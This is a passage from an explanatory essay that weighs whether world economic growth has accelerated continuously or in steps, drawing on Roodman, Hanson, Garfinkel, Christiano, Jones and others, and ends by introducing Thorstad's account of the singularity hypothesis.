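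Those odds assume the model is right. Errors in the ancient figures change the date surprisingly little. When Roodman lowered all the figures by a margin that grows with their age, the median moved to 2050, and when he raised them it moved to 2043. Other choices matter more. With yearly instead of ten-yearly data after 1950, the median is 2073, and with data going back a million years it is 2041 or 2060. If the series stops in 2000, the median is 2031, so nineteen more years of data moved it sixteen years later and shortened the expected wait only from 31 years to 28.

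### What the curve implies for growth in 2019

The formula given earlier, years left = 1/(B × current growth rate), can also be solved for the growth rate. If 28 years remained in 2019 and B is 0.552, the economy should have been growing by 1/(0.552 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. Putting the 2019 level of output into Roodman's equation gives about 7%. Actual growth in his series that year was 2.9%.

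The gap arises because the model forecasts growth from the size of the economy alone, ignoring its recent growth rate, so it implies that growth should have more than doubled at once. Starting from the actual rate instead puts the date at about 2081. Roodman's line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019. At 3% a year, output in 2037 would be about $125 trillion.

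The table extends the comparison to the whole series. The last column gives the growth rates that Roodman's fitted values imply at the start and end of each period, leaving out the random shocks and the tiny loss term.

| Period | Average growth in Roodman's series (% a year) | Growth implied by the curve, start to end (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005 | 0.02 to 0.02 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
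| 1–1500 | 0.08 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.40 to 0.56 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84 | 0.56 to 0.71 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.71 to 1.2 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| 1950–1990 | 4.2 | 1.7 to 4.1 |
| 1990–2019 | 3.5 | 4.1 to 7.1 |

For most of the first seventeen centuries CE, the world economy grew at about half the rate the curve predicts, or less. It grew faster than predicted from 1820 to 1990 and has grown more slowly than predicted since. The economy was 14 times as large in 2019 as in 1950. According to the curve, its growth rate should have quadrupled over that period, but it fell from nearly 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s.

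Roodman ran a stricter test, and the result counted against his own model. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated the next stretch many times, and compared the actual figure with the simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 all fell at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, and the chance of a given three consecutive figures all landing above the 90th would be one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

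The misfits are therefore more than noise, but they don't by themselves favour a sudden jump in the growth rate. Roodman's statistical tests firmly reject a single constant growth rate for all of history, but they don't compare his curve with a few constant rates separated by jumps.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already tried that alternative in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which models world output over two million years as a series of a few "modes", each growing at its own constant rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows much faster than the rest, so growth in the whole economy rises once the new mode is large enough to matter.

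One version of Hanson's model adds four exponential curves together. The other, which he prefers, uses three, plus a number for each transition that measures how far the new growth mode replaces the old. The switch is sharp if, for example, farming replaces hunting by competing for the same land and labour, and gradual if industry and farming help each other.

| Mode | Four modes added: doubling time | Began to dominate | Three modes combined: doubling time | Began to dominate |
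|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's three-mode and four-mode versions both miss the data by less than 2% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola he could fit, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favors his versions, because they have eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has three. A better check is to fit the models to data up to 1900 and compare their forecasts for the twentieth century. The four-mode version forecast 35-fold growth in output, close to the 37-fold growth in Hanson's data, while the three-mode version forecast only 22-fold growth.

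Hanson's preferred version also implies too much growth today. It gives the farming and industrial modes equal weight in 2020, which puts growth midway between their two rates, at about 5.5% a year, compared with the actual 3%. Part of the excess comes from his data. The economist Brad De Long, who compiled them, added a fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better products, which raises growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. That adjustment accounts for less than half of the gap.

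In the three-mode version, each mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it, and the economy grows a few hundredfold before the next begins. If the pattern held once more, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next mode. In Hanson's example, the transition would become noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

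The timing is much less certain. Judged by how much the economy grew during the hunting and farming modes, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, but another way of measuring that growth gives 2067 or 2075. The speed also depends on the version, and with four modes the next doubling time could be anything from a few weeks to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, possibly within 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay from the same month, Hanson (1998) estimated from people's willingness to save that very fast growth was about a century and a half away. By December 2000, Hanson (2000) claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

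These forecasts rest on two transitions between economic modes, plus a third that compares economic growth with the growth of animal brains, which Hanson admits is not directly comparable. The hunting mode depends on two early population estimates. One of them, half a million people at around 750,000 BCE, seems to be a slip. Roodman multiplied the original study's population density by its assumed area and got 9.65 million, about twenty times as many. When he wrote to the study's author, Kenneth Weiss, Weiss readily assumed the paper had an error.

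### How much anyone knows about early growth

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the data behind Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel accepts that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that the increase continued an older trend. He concludes that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

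His main complaint is that most of the premodern figures are close to guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The complaint also applies to Roodman, who, like Kremer, took his early population figures from McEvedy and Jones. McEvedy and Jones were candid about their methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

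Roodman's population figures give some support to Garfinkel's suspicion. They put world population at 7 million in 4000 BCE, 14 million in 3000, 27 million in 2000 and 50 million in 1000. This near-doubling every thousand years looks more like an assumption than a series of counts. The growth is also steady, whereas Roodman's B implies that the economy's increase in size should have tripled its growth rate over this period.

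Other sources offer little independent support. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date, but Roodman points out that authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. One database's own estimated margins of error are 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Income estimates are weaker still. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the same land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 because he assumed that income follows population.

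Errors of this size can create or remove an acceleration. In Roodman's table, population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and by about 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If the world had 252 million people in the year 1 instead of 168 million, an error well within the stated margin, growth would instead have slowed slightly, from 0.041% a year to 0.037%.

The result also depends on the starting year. Output grew by 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and the year 1, and by 0.08% a year between the year 1 and 1500. With a B of 0.55, growth should have been about four times as fast in the second period, because the economy was much larger. The data show growth speeding up if they start in 10,000 BCE, but if they start in 5000 BCE, when farming was already spreading, they show a roughly constant growth rate for six and a half thousand years.

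Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that he believes economists had not used before, including radiocarbon dates. Researchers use these dates as a rough guide to population, assuming that more people leave more remains. These records often contain isolated bursts of fast growth rather than a steady build-up. Garfinkel judges that the best-grounded datasets are at least weakly in tension with Kremer's claim, though he describes his overall conclusion as one of significant ignorance.

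If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition, something other than the size of the world economy must have triggered it. Economic historians have proposed many causes. Robert Allen, for example, argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable for the English to develop labour-saving machines that would have lost money elsewhere. Premodern economies also had features that could have held growth down for millennia. They got their energy from plants, animals, wind and water. Few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. If a country removed several of these constraints over two or three centuries, its growth would rise for a long time and then level off.

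Newer work on productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, also finds breaks. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that the yearly amount changed only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again find that constant additions fit better across countries and periods, and that professional forecasts follow the same pattern. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of earlier sections.) In the growth equation, constant additions mean that B is −1 between the breaks, so percentage growth slowly falls. Productivity leaves out the growth of labour and capital, so these results don't establish how world output behaved, but they are evidence against the idea that the underlying technology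 sped up smoothly.

### The case for continuous acceleration

Garfinkel argued against Kremer's strict version, in which growth rises in full proportion to output (B = 1). Growth still accelerates at any B above zero, and Roodman's estimate is 0.55, so evidence against B = 1 does not refute Roodman's version. But that version still needs evidence that B was above zero. If growth was flat from 5000 BCE to 1500, as the standard figures suggest and better ones might confirm, the early record gives no sign of a positive B, and the whole case has to rest on the centuries since.

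Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is willing to base the case for continuous acceleration on data from after 1500. In a reply to Garfinkel, he accepts that the population figures between the year 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use. Discarding them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but also removes evidence against it, because growth in those centuries was slower than a hyperbola predicts. Garfinkel considers only the data after 1500 fairly reliable, and in that period the growth rate rose century after century, which is a poor fit for a model that jumps from one constant rate to another.

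A slow step would fit the data better, since growth would also rise for several centuries during the transition. Unlike a continuing curve, a slow step eventually stops rising. Growth stopped rising some time after 1950, and Christiano himself counts the recent slowdown and the slow growth before 1500 as the two main pieces of quantitative evidence against continuous acceleration.

Christiano also argues that the step-change view gets more credit than it deserves. A history with three separate growth rates has more adjustable parameters than a single curve, so it should fit the data better even if it is false. He thinks people take it seriously mainly because of a popular impression that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden, and that impression comes from the same sort of guesswork as the population figures. He distrusts the radiocarbon record too, because the remains people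 leave depend on how they live as well as on how many there are. Its bursts of growth also come at different times in different regions, as they would if growth were accelerating unevenly.

Simplicity is a reasonable tie-breaker, but its weight depends on whether one expects hunting, farming and industrial societies to follow the same rule. Another commenter on Garfinkel's post leans towards sudden changes because he can name specific events that would have caused them, whereas the story of steady improvement seems vague to him. Christiano replies that a long list of causes weakens this argument, because many small pushes add up to a gradual acceleration unless they all happened together. He grants that a jump makes sense for farming, since growth in the food people grew could have been hidden for a long time by the much larger amount they foraged.

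Roodman's simulations show that a sudden take-off does not need a sudden cause. He simulated an economy that starts with plenty of people but little technology, capital or education, and let output feed back into all of them. Output hardly moves for a very long time and then explodes within a few centuries. Roodman chose the starting values to put the explosion around 1800, so the date is not evidence for the model, but one unchanging set of equations produces both the long stagnation and the explosion. If the initial stocks of technology, capital and education are 0.3% smaller, the economy never takes off. The abruptness of the Industrial Revolution is therefore weak evidence for a step. The levelling-off afterwards is better evidence, because these equations would not produce it.

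On balance, the data before 1500 are too poor to decide between the two readings, and the data since then fit a slow step better than Roodman's curve. That judgement rests on a single transition, and a pause of some decades in a longer acceleration would look the same. Roodman notes that other slowdowns in history each ended in a burst of innovation.

### What each reading implies for the future

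If growth has accelerated continuously, much faster growth is the default, and the open question is when it will come. The date of 2047 deserves little confidence because it starts from a growth rate higher than the world's actual one. Starting from the actual rate moves the date to the 2080s, but output still goes to infinity. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that an economy with this kind of feedback is unstable and could shrink as well as grow. In one simulation he added a stock of natural resources that renews itself slowly and that production uses up. The extra resources bring the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then exhausts them and output collapses almost to nothing. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly because the people in it never change their behaviour as the resources run out.

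If growth has risen in steps, there is no curve to extend to a singularity date. Growth could stay near its present rate, drift down, as it would if productivity keeps rising by constant amounts, or take another step. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, considers how much of his case would survive if growth had come in steps in *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. His best guess is that the past fits continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data ruled that out, he would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's, which also implies a dramatic acceleration this century. He concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

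Karnofsky's second point is stronger. His main argument, that machines able to do research could make growth explode, comes from economists' models of growth and not from the shape of the historical curve, so it would be somewhat weaker without the curve but not refuted. He also uses history to answer people who say that explosive growth would break a long pattern of constant growth and therefore needs extraordinary evidence. One past step up in the growth rate is enough to answer them, because it shows that constant growth has ended before.

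The chance of another step up in growth depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. Between 10,000 BCE and 2019 the world went through two such steps, farming and industry. That is one every six thousand years, and if steps arrive at random at that rate, the chance of one in any given century is under 2%. It is also one every eight or so doublings. A century of 3% growth contains more than four doublings, which makes the chance about 40%. Measuring in doublings makes sense if steps come from accumulated knowledge and the number of people trying things, and measuring in years makes sense if they come from accidents of climate, geography or politics. Two events are too few to tell which measure is right, so any estimate of the chance of another step needs an account of what would cause it.

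## The objection that growth has been steady since the nineteenth century

Growth has not sped up in the best-documented part of economic history. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), a review of the theory that ties growth to research, reports that output per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply income almost twentyfold. In that time Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers, but the long-run growth rate did not change.

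US growth since 1900 also fits the feedback argument poorly. The US population more than quadrupled between 1900 and 2020, and total output rose nearly fiftyfold. With the B of 0.55 that Roodman estimated for the world, an economy fifty times larger should grow more than eight times as fast, but US output grows more slowly today than it did in 1900.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reports that empirical work on growth has not taken the prospect of unbounded growth rates seriously, mainly because productivity growth has not accelerated in recent years. Economists' standard models assume that productivity and income will keep rising steadily. On this view, extending a growth curve that starts in 10,000 BCE gives guesses about ancient economies more weight than modern economic data.

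### The record since 1870

The steadiness is real but approximate. The table gives growth in output per person according to Maddison, whose estimates Roodman also used.

| Period | United States (% a year) | Britain | France | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
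| 1973–2001 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

US growth averaged between 1.6% and 2.5% a year in every period after 1870, although these averages hide the Great Depression, which Davidson calls the only real exception to the American trend. From 2000 to 2024, growth was only about 1.3% a year, according to US national accounts. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the slides for a talk on his review, Jones (2023) still draws one straight line of 2.0% a year from 1880 to 2020, because two slow decades barely change a trend that long.

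Europe's record is much less regular. Britain's growth rate more than doubled between 1870 and 1973, which might well look like acceleration to someone who had only the British figures. Britain was also richer than the United States in 1870, so the frontier was growing at about 1% a year at the start of the period, and using the United States to represent it makes the record look smoother than it was. But Europe's fast decades after 1945 don't support the case for acceleration, because European countries were rebuilding and adopting methods that American firms already used. Once most of the gap had closed, their growth fell back to the American rate.

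Growth in world output also slowed, from nearly 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s to about 3%. Roughly half of the decline came from population growth, which halved, and the rest from slower growth in output per person. So growth in world output, which had risen for centuries, has been falling for more than fifty years.

These figures are imperfect because statisticians find it hard to value new products. If they miss some of the gain from a better phone or medicine, true growth is higher than 2%. But the error could hide an acceleration only if it kept getting larger, and the figures also leave out much of the value of the first light bulbs and antibiotics.

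### Research effort rose and growth did not

Steady growth is hard to explain because research effort rose. In Romer's model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to about a million by the late 1980s, yet growth had not risen.

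Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the gap between research effort and growth for the whole economy and for single technologies. They define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If research productivity is constant, growth should rise and fall with research effort.

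Computer chips are their best-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, which is growth of 35% a year. To keep to that schedule, companies such as Intel and Samsung needed 18 times as many researchers for each doubling after about four decades as they had at the start. If research productivity had stayed constant, chip density would have ended up growing 18 times as fast. Instead, research productivity fell by about 7% a year, halving every ten years.

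In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling. The group also studied yields of corn, cotton, soybeans and wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and data on individual firms. In nearly every case, maintaining a given percentage rate of improvement took more and more research.

Each further 1% improvement gets harder as technology advances, and in the idea production function 1−φ measures how fast. The estimates Jones lists assume that researchers do not duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). The last column is 2 raised to the power 1−φ.

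| Technology | 1−φ | Research needed for the next 1% after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| US economy as a whole | about 3 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | about 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Ideas get harder to find most slowly in chips, even though chips are the paper's most famous example of the difficulty. Chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling made the next only slightly harder. Crop yields rose far less relative to the increase in research effort.

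Economists disagree about whether to describe ideas as getting "harder to find". An essay published by the OECD illustrates the dispute with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. Because the annual gain stayed the same as yields rose, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and his co-authors count this fall as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Their critics reply that the same amount of research still produces the same annual gain.

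In the idea production function, a constant gain in bushels means that φ is 0 and 1−φ is 1, so both sides can agree on the numbers. They also agree that a constant percentage growth rate would have needed more researchers. The estimate that 1−φ is 3 for the whole economy is a stronger claim, because it implies that even the absolute gains per researcher are shrinking.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose. Growth in a firm's patents is about as closely linked to its productivity growth as before, but the productivity growth left after accounting for patents has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on the productivity slowdown that began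 in advanced economies about fifty years ago, likewise suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can patent smaller steps than they used to. But even if Fort and her co-authors are right, their finding makes little difference to the feedback argument. That argument needs research to raise output, and it matters little whether the extra effort fails to produce ideas or produces ideas that don't reach customers. The difference would matter to a government choosing between paying for more research and removing obstacles to new firms.

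### How growing research effort can hold growth steady

Jones's explanation of the puzzle is semi-endogenous growth, in which the steady rate comes from two trends that offset each other. Write R for the number of researchers. The idea production function from earlier, with R in place of the whole population, gives

growth rate of A = gR^λ / A^(1−φ)

More researchers raise the top of the fraction. Better technology raises the bottom, provided φ is below 1. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and the bottom rise at the same percentage rate. The top rises at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the bottom rises at 1−φ times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

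growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of researchers) / (1−φ)

This is the long-run rate given earlier for a steadily growing population, with researchers in place of the population as a whole.

With λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3, the estimate for the US economy, technology improves by 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. If a government doubles research staff overnight and the number then keeps rising by 3% a year, technology at first improves by 2% a year. The rate then falls back towards 1% because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner. By Jones's formula, half of the boost is gone after 14 years. Technology ends up 26% better than it would have been, but grows no faster. With the estimate for chips, 0.2, the same boost would take about 200 years to lose half its strength.

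Temporary boosts of this kind account for most of modern growth. Jones divides the 2% annual growth in US output per person since the 1950s roughly as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year | Why it cannot continue for ever |
|---|---|---|
| More years of schooling | 0.5 | People can spend only part of their lives in school |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
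| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | Waste cannot fall below zero |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It can, if population keeps growing |

Jones presents this as a rough calculation. He assumes that 1% more researchers eventually raises income by a third of 1%, and he takes his rough figure for talent from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. Even allowing for large errors, population growth supplied only a small part of the 2%, and the rest came from gains that a country can make only once. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and the share of young Americans finishing high school or college has hardly changed since the 1990s.

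Several separate changes, each with its own beginning and end, happened to add up to nearly the same growth rate in the United States for a long time, so its steadiness looks less like a law.

### Whether the end of population feedback explains the steady rate

Feedback theorists reply, using the same equation, that growth accelerated as long as more output led to more people. The demographic transition ended that link, so their theory implies that acceleration should have stopped.

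Davidson dates the change in developed countries to about 1880, after which fertility fell even though incomes were rising. From then on, extra output raised incomes and lengthened schooling but had little effect on population size.

Economists have offered different reasons why families became smaller. In a 2001 model by Jones, people have fewer children once they are rich enough. In a 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster technical change makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them for longer. In both models, growth accelerates until the transition and is steady afterward.

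Suppose technology doubles and the next 1% improvement then takes eight times as much research as before, as the estimate for the modern economy implies. In Kremer's Malthusian world, with a land share of one third, the number of potential inventors also rises eightfold, so growth continues at the same rate. In a modern economy, doubled technology makes people about twice as rich, or somewhat more once investment catches up. If they spend a fixed share of income on research, research effort rises only two- or threefold, and growth slows unless something else adds researchers.

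The reply looks somewhat ad hoc. Economists already knew that modern growth was steady when they built these models, and they included a fall in fertility partly to reproduce it. If the growth rate had simply risen once, gradually, around the Industrial Revolution, without any feedback, growth would also have been steady afterwards.

Feedback theorists can explain the steady growth by the fall in fertility, which is among the best-documented facts in social history, whereas attempts to rescue a theory usually need an assumption that nobody can check. Falling fertility breaks the link from higher output to more people, without which the feedback cannot run. The explanation is also testable, because the same equation requires income growth to decline when the number of researchers stops growing.

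The dates only partly fit the theory. US growth rose in the nineteenth century and levelled off after about 1870, as the theory requires. British families began to shrink in the 1870s, which also fits well, but British growth was slow until 1950 and then sped up. French couples had begun to have fewer children by about 1800, long before their neighbours, yet French growth still accelerated in the nineteenth century. American fertility also fell through most of that century, although immigration and low death rates kept the population growing fast.

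Single countries may be the wrong unit to study, because ideas cross borders. If the whole world's population contributed to the feedback, the feedback should have lasted until the 1960s, when population growth peaked, and the growth of world output did peak at about that time. But then frontier income per person should also have kept accelerating until the 1960s, and it didn't. If only the rich countries that did most of the research contributed, it makes more sense that the feedback ended near 1900.

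A fall in births should also have ended the acceleration gradually. Fewer births in 1880 would have meant fewer inventors only from about 1910, and the populations of rich countries kept growing through the twentieth century.

Davidson is about 75% confident that human population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth of income. This is a persuasive explanation of why growth stopped accelerating, since each step in it has some independent support. It does not explain why growth then stayed so close to 2%. The theory predicts steady growth only if the number of researchers grows steadily, and that happened only because rich countries kept moving a larger share of their workers into research.

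### A lasting equilibrium, a pause or a passage to slowdown

The length of the steady period matters less for forecasting than what kind of period it was. It could be a lasting equilibrium, a pause in a longer acceleration, or a transition from past acceleration to slower growth.

#### The case for an equilibrium

If 2% is an equilibrium, something must hold the economy there, and theorists have had great trouble saying what. In most models that generate technological progress internally, growth is steady only if some parameter takes one exact value. In Romer's model, φ must be exactly 1. Suppose the number of researchers is constant and growth starts at 2% a year. If φ is 0.9, growth falls to 1.5% after 150 years and keeps falling towards zero. If φ is 1.1, growth reaches 2.9% after 150 years and becomes infinite after 500. No known force sets φ at 1. Economists call this problem the linearity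 critique, and Davidson cites a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models has the same weakness.

Steady growth is still possible under the proof, since some mechanism could push a parameter to the required value and keep it there, as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. But the proof means that a steady past is weak evidence for a steady future until someone identifies the mechanism.

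Semi-endogenous growth allows any φ below 1, but it needs population to grow at a constant rate. Jones answers that population is different from machines or ideas because reproduction is proportional by nature, as when one cell becomes two and then four. This explains why population grows by a percentage rather than a fixed number, but not why the percentage should stay the same, and birth rates have changed enormously since 1880.

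Jones thinks better education cannot replace growth in the number of researchers as a source of economic growth. Researchers' skill would grow without limit only if children whose parents had twice as much skill learned twice as much in each hour of school, and he finds essentially no evidence for that. Twenty years of schooling makes a better researcher than ten, but this is a one-time gain.

Pietro Peretto's 2020 model, *Robust Endogenous Growth*, is the most direct attempt to describe a mechanism that keeps growth steady. Research in the model has increasing returns, which would normally make growth explode. But a growing market attracts new firms that each need their own research, so research money spreads over more firms and the amount behind any one product does not keep rising. Profits fall when too many firms enter and rise when too few do, so firms enter at the rate that keeps growth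 steady, without any parameter needing an exact value.

Davidson finds two consequences of Peretto's model hard to believe. The number of firms should grow faster than the population, but in many industries a few large firms have been taking a larger share of the market. And if a government banned new firms, output would become infinite in a finite time. The wider family of such models also assumes that research on each product stays as productive as ever, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has declined even for individual products and firms. Some balancing force may still exist, as in Peretto's model, and Davidson slightly raises his estimate of future steady growth for this reason.

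#### The case for a pause

On the pause reading, growth tends to accelerate over the long run, and the past century is an interruption that occurred because higher output stopped leading to more people. The strength of this reading is that it doesn't require a parameter to take an exact value. If output again led to more people, or to more of something that could do their work, the increasing returns from non-rival ideas would still be there. Its weakness is that we can't determine from the growth record whether the acceleration has paused or ended. There is also no natural reason for higher output to start raising population again. Rich people have not gone back to having large families, and the best guess from the past hundred years is that they won't.

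#### The case for a slowdown

The slowdown reading has the most direct support, because the sources of past growth are visibly running out. The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electric light, running water and the petrol engine, could happen only once. By his estimates, US productivity rose only about a third as fast from 1970 to 2014 as from 1920 to 1970. Growth in income per person slowed much less, partly because women were entering paid work and people were still spending longer in school.

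Gordon's claim is about the quality of inventions, which is hard to judge in advance. In 1870 few people could have predicted the inventions of the next fifty years. The argument from population does not depend on such judgement. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what happens in models of idea-driven growth if population shrinks instead of settling at eight or ten billion. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to stay constant. In the 2019 United Nations figures he uses, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Later UN estimates for China are close to 1.

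Jones calls the outcome the "Empty Planet". Researchers become fewer every year and each new idea is harder to find, so income per person approaches a ceiling while the population dwindles. Suppose income per person starts out growing at 1% a year and population shrinks by 1% a year. With 1−φ = 3 and λ = 1, his formula for the ceiling is

final income / present income = (1 + 3 × 1%/1%)^(1/3) = 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6

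Income per person would level off at about 60% above today's. Under the same formulas, growth would be about 0.28% a year after 50 years and 0.13% after a century. With another pair of estimates from Bloom's work, the ceiling is about 90% above today's income. In Romer's model, where ideas do not get harder to find, the ceiling is 170% above it.

If the population stays constant instead of shrinking, income rises without any ceiling, though ever more slowly, because a fixed number of researchers keeps making discoveries. In the example above, growth with a constant population would be 0.4% a year after 50 years.

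Several things could delay or reverse this. Most of the world's potential researchers have never had the chance to do research, and Jones lists the development of China and India and the removal of barriers to women among the forces that could keep growth up. Fertility might also recover if groups with large families become a larger share of the population. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have more than seven children per woman. But in a version of his model where society can choose its birth rate, if a country waits too long to raise it, the best policy available may no longer restore growth.

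Of the three readings, the equilibrium has the least support. The 2% growth rate was a sum of temporary gains, the theories that make it permanent rely on doubtful conditions, and growth since 2000 has been slower just as the gains from schooling gave out. If nothing new takes over the work of researchers, growth will most likely slow. Davidson says he found steady growth harder to explain with growth theory than he expected, and so gave more weight to the possibility that the recent period is a transition, either to slower growth or back to acceleration.

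### How much 120 steady years can rule out

Davidson, like Karnofsky, also argues from the fact that growth has risen before. Since nobody fully understands why it rose, he thinks it would be strange to rule out another rise because of 120 years of steady growth. He calls this the ignorance story.

A rough calculation can estimate the chance that steady growth ends this century. Suppose we know only that the steady period has lasted 120 years and that we are equally likely to be at any point in it. The chance that it lasts at least another t years is then 120/(120 + t). For the 74 years to 2100 that is 62%, which leaves a 38% chance that steady growth ends by then. If growth is as likely to fall as to rise, the chance of a rise is 19%, and the rise might take growth to 4% rather than 30%. This estimate deserves little weight because it depends on treating our date as random. It supports Davidson's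 modest claim that another rise is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one.

The usual reply is that recent data deserve more weight than old data because they come from censuses, tax records and surveys, and describe a world with low birth rates, organised research and global trade. Davidson accepts this for near-term forecasts but relies more on the long series as the forecast horizon lengthens.

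However, accurate data let us measure the growth rate since 1900 precisely, but they provide little evidence about how often growth rates change. For that question, a single unbroken period counts as one observation, no matter how good its statistics are. An economist in 1700 with perfect accounts for the previous 150 years would have had excellent evidence of slow growth and no warning that it would speed up in the nineteenth century.

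A better reason to favour the recent data is their relevance. They cover several inventions that contemporaries expected to transform the economy, and growth kept the same pace through all of them. Anyone who expects the next invention to do more needs to explain how it differs from electricity. On the feedback theory, electric motors and computers could raise income for decades without restarting the acceleration, because they made workers more productive without adding workers and helped researchers without replacing them. No machine in those 150 years could do the work of the researchers themselves.

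## What the singularity hypothesis claims and how it bears on growth rates

The singularity hypothesis concerns machines that could do the work of researchers, especially designing better machines. Its best-known form predicts a runaway rise in machine intelligence. Any effect on the growth of gross world product is a further claim that needs its own argument.

### A quantity, an acceleration and a break in history

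Thorstad follows Eden and colleagues' 2012 essay collection in dividing every singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a break in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows as they improve themselves. The break comes when humanity's fate depends on machines far more intelligent than any person.

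Defenders of the hypothesis mean a very large gap when they say "far more intelligent". The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) imagines a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Growth that slowed soon after machines overtook people would not produce such machines, so Thorstad insists that the acceleration must last for the hypothesis to be true.

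Some readers find this too strict. In the comments on *Summary*, a forum post summarizing Thorstad's paper, one reader argues that a few days of explosive growth would be enough, because the break happens as soon as people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. Another commenter replies that growth which soon fades is like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The disagreement affects what counts as evidence, because on the first reader's view the hypothesis requires only that machines overtake people, which they could do without accelerating.

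### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

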